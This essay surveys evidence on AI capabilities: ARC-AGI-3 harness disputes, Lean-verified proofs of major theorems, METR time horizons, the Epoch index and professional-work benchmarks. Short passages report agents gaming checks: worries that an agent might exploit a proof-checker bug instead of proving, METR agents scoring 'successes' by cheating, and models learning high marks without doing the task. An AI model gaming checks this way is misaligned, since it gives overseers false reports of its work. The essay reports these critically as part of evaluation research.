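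Schema is a clearer case of human help. It makes the model write out each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened, and plan with it. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure whether models experiment and test theories unprompted, but Schema prompts them to do so. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games where it had scored 13.3% and 38.3%. The figure is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

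Memory is different because people keep their thoughts from one move to the next, and the foundation's policy is to give humans and AI the same test. Under the standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after each move and has to rely on whatever it wrote down. The foundation replied, in effect, that a future general AI should manage anyway. According to Noqta, Chollet would exclude harnesses that people build for the benchmark but allow general settings that any customer can use. That rule allows the adapter.

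ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra once at each reasoning setting on the semi-private games, and the results are relevant to the dispute. Costs are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
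| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. Constantin concludes that the scaffolding mattered more than the amount of reasoning, and in this test it did. But the adapter only preserves and condenses what the model has already seen and worked out, so the understanding of the game still has to come from the model.

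The costs fit this explanation. The adapter runs were cheaper at every setting, and where both harnesses solved the same game at the same setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. A model that doesn't have to rediscover the rules on every move can use fewer tokens for reasoning. If the adapter were doing extra work for the model, its runs would probably have cost more.

Oddly, under the standard harness, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. The gap of 18 points on 55 games is a little over two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. ARC Prize offers no explanation. One possibility is that with private reasoning switched off, the model reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while on the low setting it reasons in private and the harness does not keep that reasoning. Comparing the notes from the two sets of runs could test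 this.

The standard harness therefore seems to have measured both how well a model learns a game and how well it writes notes to itself. Note-taking is a useful skill, but a reader can't tell from a low score which skill the model lacked. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had both scored below 1%. OpenAI later looked at similar runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the harness caused much of the model's confusion. Some of the apparent reasoning errors in the older models may have had the same cause.

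ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. The standard score is better for comparing models under identical conditions. The adapter score is closer to what a customer would get from a product that keeps the model's reasoning.

### Fewer actions than people, at a higher price

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually uses about as many actions as a person. The foundation had expected efficiency to still distinguish humans from AI even after models could finish the games.

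The comparison is uneven. The foundation paid its testers for completing games, not for using few actions, and limited their time. Trying a key to see what it does takes a person about a second, which is often quicker than thinking. A model can consider dozens of possible moves between actions without adding to its action count. On the other hand, the baseline includes only people who finished the level, which makes it harder to beat than the performance of an average tester. Astra clearly needs less experience of these games than people used, but nobody has tested whether people could have managed with less if they had been paid to.

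People still cost less than Astra. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize's testers cost about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus another $5 for each one they completed. They completed 42% of their attempts at the public games, so if the semi-private games are about as hard, a completed game cost roughly $35, around a tenth of Astra's cost. ARC Prize also estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of energy per game, but that isn't comparable with Astra's cost, which is a retail price that covers much more than electricity.

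Each of the Astra runs also cost more than the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. Anyone comparing Astra with another model should check the spending limit for each.

### What the foundation believed in March

The launch paper made strong claims about what models couldn't do. It said that language models "remain bound to task-specific training" and can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and its answers can be checked exactly. It described efficient adaptation to new problems as "still well outside our reach". When the foundation released its data on human players, it presented the dataset as evidence that "we do not yet have AGI".

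ARC Prize's tone had changed by September, when it called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". It wrote that the model had met the standard of exploring an unfamiliar world, working out how it operates and achieving goals without instructions. It also stressed that this did not prove general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. The foundation had already warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

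One of its March predictions has held up well. It expected the best general ideas from third-party harnesses to move into the models and the services around them, as step-by-step reasoning already had. In the September tests, Astra invented a compact notation to track each game, with notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote software for each game without being told what to write. In tu93, it began with a program to find paths through the maze, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. In July, Schema had to make models do something similar.

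The claim that models can't adapt to unfamiliar tasks looks wrong if the games were really unfamiliar to Astra. But if OpenAI had trained it on thousands of similar games, models could still depend on task-specific training.

### Could practice on similar games explain the jump?

Training on similar games could explain some of Astra's score. The foundation warned in March that a developer might train a model on large numbers of generated lookalikes. This is feasible because the format has been public since the July 2025 previews and a computer can check whether a player has won, and the attention the scores attract gives developers a reason to try. OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained Astra on. The suspicion is reasonable given the history of the benchmark's first two versions, and because OpenAI was studying its results on the benchmark a few weeks before it released Astra.

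The competition shows how much preparation can raise scores. In June, Tufa Labs was leading with a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python programs, and in December the team won with 72.56%, on games it had never seen. Its system has tools that the standard harness doesn't give models, so its score isn't comparable with theirs. But if a specialised system that runs offline can do this well, a high score on the private games doesn't require broad intelligence. The results for ARC-AGI-2 also support this conclusion. According to Faisal, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

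Other evidence suggests that practice is not the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when it got a better memory, with no new training, so the model already had some of the ability it had seemed to lack. The private games use different mechanics from the public ones, so copying public solutions would not be enough to solve them. Several companies' models now score above 95% with an adapter or about 50% to 80% without one. Broad improvement would produce that pattern, but so would several companies practising on the same kind of game.

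ARC Prize's own check for overfitting can't establish whether a model has overfitted. It compares the model's scores on the public games, which anyone can train on, with its scores on the semi-private ones. But the foundation's launch paper described the public games as easier for both humans and AI, while its testing policy now describes them as harder. It's difficult to interpret a change in the gap between the scores without knowing how large the gap should be for a model that hasn't practised. If a model scores almost 100% on both sets, there is almost no gap to measure.

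The most direct evidence would be a statement from OpenAI on how many games of this type, if any, Astra's training included. Failing that, researchers could run the experiment on an open-weight model, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with the murder mysteries. They would train one copy on generated lookalike games and another on unrelated tasks, then test both on the private games and on unfamiliar games in another format. If the practised copy improved only in the ARC format, practice would plausibly explain much of Astra's score.

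As another test, other designers could build new games after Astra's release that use text or sound instead of a coloured grid, and test people to check that the games are as hard as the originals. A model that has learned how to explore should do about as well on the new games. Swapping the colour codes or turning the grid on its side would take less work but be less informative, because developers who generate practice games can easily include those variations.

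The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether models can come up with new ideas. If current models start near zero again, that wouldn't show that they had only learned the games, because inventing ideas is a different ability from working out the rules of a game.

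## Results nobody had before: open problems in mathematics and science

A model that solves an open problem in mathematics can't have memorised the answer, because no solution was known. The designers of an ARC game, by contrast, already know how to win it, and a developer can train a model on thousands of similar games.

Solving an open problem is evidence of a real advance only if the problem was still open. In 2025, OpenAI staff announced solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but those solutions were already in the literature. It also matters what the model had to work from. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal model had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, explains that the model followed a 1995 account of the original proof. Translating that proof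 into Lean was a huge feat, but the ideas were already in print.

Solutions to open problems reuse published ideas, as most human proofs do. A model that solves an open problem can't have copied the answer, but its solution doesn't show how far it went beyond its training material.

### What Lean certifies

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a person or a model writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof as code. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows. The outcome of this check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

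Lean's kernel can't check that a formal statement matches the theorem announced. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove it, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the kernel will then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

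A paper's Lean code doesn't always cover its main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, and by Xena's count, the code for about 38 of the 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

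Sometimes a theorem's statement is too long to check easily. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine the theorem's meaning, and one blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

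The kernel may also have bugs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, since these checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

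### The Riemann hypothesis

For a number *s* greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

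The positions of the zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. If Riemann was right, a standard formula for the number of primes up to *x* is off by at most a constant times √*x* × log *x*. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 78,628, an error of about 130, when √*x* is 1,000.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function obey the hypothesis, and Anthropic reported that Claude had raised this minimum to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* commented that the hypothesis itself was no closer to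 a solution.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof on 20 November. In a letter quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge describes who did what between 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result, and 16 November. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified "toy" setting, and found the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. Alpöge writes that "Claude began to leave me in awe" from that point on.

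The letter gives one example of Claude's contribution. The proof is based on a method that Stepanov used on a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. That method relies on multiplicity, the number of times a zero repeats, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum of length *X* over powers of primes, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, so a sum of length one million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge says there were tens of suggestions as surprising as this one.

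This is one participant's account, and Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, though the account does credit the human with much of the strategy. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, also judged that this proof, unlike other recent results from AI, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. The failure in August doesn't settle how much Alpöge mattered, because OpenAI's October result didn't exist then and Claude may have improved since. A fair test would give the same model the problem without Alpöge's plan. It would have to use the November version, since later ones may train on the published proof.

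*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports four checks of the proof. This evidence that the proof is correct doesn't depend on anyone's account.

| Question | What could go wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | A slip in a definition changes the theorem | The statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it |
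| Does the code compile? | An error leaves a gap in the proof | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | It proves a similar but easier theorem | Two independent tools confirmed the match |
| Is the proof valid? | A bug in a checker lets a false step through | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

The first check was unusually easy because people had written the formal statement before there was a proof, so nobody could have tailored it to suit Claude's argument. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the formalization.

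*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no extra assumption is hidden in its 17 million lines. Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which makes the test less independent. But the scripts are public, and other people got the same result in their own runs.

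The outline in Alpöge's letter made no sense to experts, and one told Quanta Magazine that the formal proof in Lean was "the only reason to take this seriously".

### Yang–Mills theory and uncredited work

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades without a proof that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof of this result, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). The other half, concerning the "mass gap" between empty space and the lightest particle, was still open in late November.

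OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. The committee withheld it from the public while checking it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but not "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

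Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. This is unfair to the people who did that work, and it makes the result harder to interpret as evidence about AI, because a reader who doesn't know the earlier work can't tell how much the model added. Lean doesn't help with this, since it checks whether each step is valid, not where the idea came from.

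A result can rely on earlier work and still be new. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, observed that the model had used difficult mathematics by humans, but that no human deserved credit for the solution itself. A list of the published results that a proof uses would let readers judge for themselves how much of it is new. Rubinstein has begun such a list for the Riemann proof.

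### Unpublished problems with known answers

There are too few famous open problems to measure a success rate from them. Testers can get one by writing new problems and keeping them unpublished, but then somebody has to know the answers.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations of the kind theoretical physicists do in their research. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The AI agents tested worked without hints but could search the literature and write programs. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost under $3 per problem. Because the test has only 50 problems, the agent's true success rate on similar ones could be as low as about 89%.

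The researchers first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. A model that recited or imitated its sources would be unlikely to correct such mistakes. But rechecking only the answers that differ from the human solutions can raise a model's score but not lower it, so a careful tester would also recheck a sample of the answers that match.

Another physics benchmark from the same month, *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), sorts wrong answers by cause. Weaker models mostly misunderstood the physics. Stronger ones usually applied it correctly, but sometimes gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question asked for. GPT-4's trouble with base-9 sums in 2023 came from a similar tendency to default to the common case, on far easier problems.

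Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems run by Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The later score comes from a revised version of the tier, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But corrections could explain a rise that large only if most of the original problems had been faulty.

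Practice on similar problems could have raised the FrontierMath score, as it could on any benchmark. But it is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because models also produced new results on open problems in the same months.

### How many attempts failed?

Anthropic's report of its August failure is unusual because companies mostly announce successes, and a list of successes doesn't give a success rate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, puts the number of significant results in OpenAI's October release at 706. That would be a success rate of 71% if OpenAI's models had attempted 1,000 problems, but 0.7% if they had attempted 100,000. A mathematician with a proof checker might be happy with either rate, since the checker rejects the failures. But someone who wants to know whether a model will solve the next problem needs the number of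 attempts.

Selection also affects which problems AI solves. Some of the thousands of open problems remain open only because few people have tried them, and a model that tries them all will find those. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people singled it out in advance, over decades, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This is a good answer to the objection that AI solves only the easy problems.

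Forecasts support Yudkowsky's point. A week before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters expected a proof around 2035. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that a proof with AI's help might come around 2050, and that experienced forecasters gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Nobody can say that the problem was already known to be easy. But one solved problem doesn't show how often a model guided by an expert would succeed on others as hard.

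### Do the gains stop where automatic checking stops?

All these successes come from fields with plenty of training material and answers that a person or a program can check. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in March 2026 that models can automate only fields that meet both conditions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

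Reinforcement learning depends on marking huge numbers of attempts. A program can do this for proofs, but nobody can do it for business strategies, and a model trained on unreliable marks may learn to get high marks without doing the task well. Williams suggests that models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The evidence in this section fits that argument, but it would fit even if the argument were false, because successes that anyone can confirm within days will always come mostly from checkable fields. A brilliant new idea for running a hospital would come with no proof that it worked, and finding out would take years. Testing the argument requires measuring performance in open-ended jobs directly.

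After the Riemann proof, the condition that training data must cover a problem well looks weaker, and the strict pattern-matching view looks weaker still. In March, Tao said that a proof would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If he was right, the training data contained at most the ingredients of the proof. Defenders of the coverage condition can reply that Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both in the literature, and that Claude recombined them. But if "well covered" includes every problem solvable by recombining published ideas, it excludes very little.

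Proving a theorem is only partly a verifiable task. A computer can check the finished proof, but early in Claude's work no program could have checked that √*X* was the right length for the chain. Finding a long proof takes many such judgements before there is anything to check. Training that rewards finished proofs may improve this kind of judgement, and some of the improvement could carry over to planning in other fields, though that is still an open question.

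Physics offers some support for the sceptics. *TheoPhysEval* notes that agents have led no breakthroughs in theoretical physics, despite being very good at its calculations, and discusses why. One plausible reason is that a breakthrough often starts with choosing a good question, which can't be checked against an answer key. Yang–Mills doesn't contradict this, because mathematicians had already stated precisely what a proof would have to show. Another reason may be that agents this capable are only a few months old. If agents mainly need precise questions, progress should spread to other sciences wherever researchers can supply them, but stall when agents have to choose the questions themselves.

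### Solving a problem without understanding it

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, had warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians risk losing direct experience of understanding.

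Whether solving a famous problem shows understanding is a question of construct validity. When a person solved one, others could usually learn the new idea from them, so the solution was a good sign of understanding. A proof of 17 million lines doesn't show understanding in the same way. The computer had confirmed the theorem, but people could not yet follow the argument from beginning to end. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three companies' AI tools, but its second version, from 22 November, still rests the main inequality on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

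The gap may close quickly. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length, along with a longer edition meant to be readable. Alpöge expects further simplification. A shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, though, and Williams thinks it's too early to say whether the proof contains ideas that will help elsewhere.

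The medallists' objection doesn't weaken the evidence of problem-solving ability, but it does count against a claim such as "AI understands number theory better than mathematicians do". That claim needs a different test. One could ask a model to explain the proof to number theorists who haven't read it, then see whether they can use its ideas to prove something new.

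## Comparing scores with performance in actual work

Most jobs don't produce a proof that a computer can check. Someone who wants a model to do part of an accountant's job learns little from the Riemann proof, and not much more from any single benchmark. Two measures combine many results to show how fast models are improving overall. One expresses ability in hours of human work and the other in points on a scale. Researchers have to test models on the work itself to find out whether either measure predicts usefulness.

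### Ability in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert 12 hours, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the horizon is often misread as how long a model can work alone.

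METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and α is higher for more capable models. Each time the task doubles in length, the left-hand side (the logarithm of the odds of success) drops by β. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β is 0.46.

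| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 39% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 6 hours | 61% |
| 3 hours | 72% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's summary of the best public models of February and March 2026 gives a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%, which is an eighth as long. If the same curve held at the extremes, the 99% horizon would be about 40 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. A business that needs near-certain success can't use the headline 50% horizon to judge how long a task it can give a model.

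A model's chance of success on a particular task can also be far from 50%, even when the task is as long as the model's 50% horizon. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time.

### How far to trust the horizons

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take humans. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

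METR then enlarged the test and published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023.

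The growth rate is more robust than the horizons. In a LessWrong reanalysis of the data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon measured at 12 hours could then really be about 5 or 28 hours. METR also ignores people who failed a task, many of whom would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. Including them raises the horizons by 28–47%.

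Equal multiples of the time horizon don't always represent equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's 228 older tasks was for AI and compared that with how long the task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the trend is exponential.

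The larger doubt is what kind of work the tasks represent. The older set consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, with complete instructions and automatic marking. METR compares the human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, since someone familiar with it would be quicker. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs tests on it. Agents achieved some successes by cheating. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks over eight hours.

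The November update includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) takes both results from MIT Technology Review. They show that a model can have a week-long horizon on checkable work and still fail at a job that a METR researcher does routinely. Both tasks concern research, so they don't establish how models would do at other work, such as hiring or negotiation.

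### Ability on a single scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes that each model has an ability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, related by

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

It then finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores together. A model can get a rating without taking every test, as long as its tests overlap with those of other models. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1, a model rated 169 would score 48% and one rated 174 would score 60%. On an easier, saturated benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, they would score 98.0% and 98.8%.

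Those two ratings are real. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, ahead of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. A week later, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable. The best rating had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain would take about four months, but Fable 5.2 came out only two months after GPT-6 Astra.

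A jump of that size deserves some caution, because Epoch AI estimates all the ratings together and new results can change old ones. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had earlier put GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points below its November rating. Lee also calculated ratings by subject, which show a difference that the single number hides. GPT-6 Astra got 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 had 167.

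Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index can combine so many benchmarks only because its scores have no interpretable unit. Nobody can say what a model rated 174 can do that one rated 164 can't. The index also has the same faults as the benchmarks it combines. If most benchmarks use well-specified tasks with checkable answers, combining them doesn't add the kinds of work they leave out.

### METR's trials with programmers

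In early 2025, METR tried a more direct approach. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, from open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR decided at random, task by task, whether they could use AI. Otherwise, they might have used it mainly on the hardest tasks, or on the easiest. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

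The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval about 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. At those rates, a job that takes two hours without AI would take 143 minutes with it, but the programmers would think it had taken 96.

The slowdown was measured in programmers who knew their projects very well and used tools that are now almost two years old. It was never good evidence that AI slows programmers in general. The programmers' mistaken beliefs about AI's effect on their speed are the more lasting result, because they are a reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate how much time AI saves them.

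METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Among programmers who returned from the first trial, AI now appeared to cut task time by 18%, but the confidence interval ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For newly recruited programmers, the estimated reduction was 4%, and the interval also included zero. Better tools probably account for some of the change.

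But METR warned that the new figures were unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand, which are likely the tasks where AI helps most. Tasks had also become difficult to time, because a programmer could start an agent on one job and work on something else while it ran.

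METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, avoided the refusals by having everyone use AI. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the gain from one model to the next on one task with an easily measured goal, so it can't be directly compared with the 19% slowdown.

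Larger estimates can describe the pace of a whole company's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence is the company's rise on the ECI, so if benchmarks overstate progress, this estimate may too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how much the other evidence makes up for this weakness.

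### Tests built from paid and expert work

Other testers have models do complete pieces of professional work. In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a set of tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations based on their own jobs. A task might be to write a legal brief or a care plan. Another expert from the same occupation compares the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

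Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index a month later. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields including animation, architecture and game design. Human markers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test by the research company SemiAnalysis. Specialist firms helped write its 206 tasks, which cover 11 fields, including chip design, law and materials science.

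| Test | What counts as success | First leading score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | An expert judges the work as good as a professional's, or better | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025 | 84.9%, GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept the work | 2.5%, Manus, October 2025 | 3.75%, Claude Opus 4.5, released November 2025 |
| GDPx | Varies by field; law and finance give full marks or none | 12%, Claude Opus 5.5, early November 2026 | 19.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra, late November 2026 |

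GDPval's scores are easy to overinterpret because they count ties as well as wins. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the professionals and experts call a tie in 20% of comparisons. It will win 40% and lose 40%, so it will score 60%. The score of 47.6% was therefore further below equality with the professionals than it looks, though 84.9% is well above it. The tasks also come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, and the model submits its work once, without having to question a client or respond to complaints.

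In autumn 2025, models matched or beat professionals on nearly half of GDPval tasks but produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the freelance projects. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. The freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average, compared with about seven for GDPval tasks, and many required video or 3D models rather than documents. The freelance scores are also a year old, so they don't show how many projects a model of December 2026 could finish.

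Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They prefer fields in which they expect the best models to matter most, and they present their test's difficulty as its main strength. These choices make sense for separating the leading models, but they also mean that the 19.3% score doesn't estimate how much expert work a model can do. Safety filters also lowered some scores by blocking tasks in biology and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 16.4%, is less than one standard error on 206 tasks.

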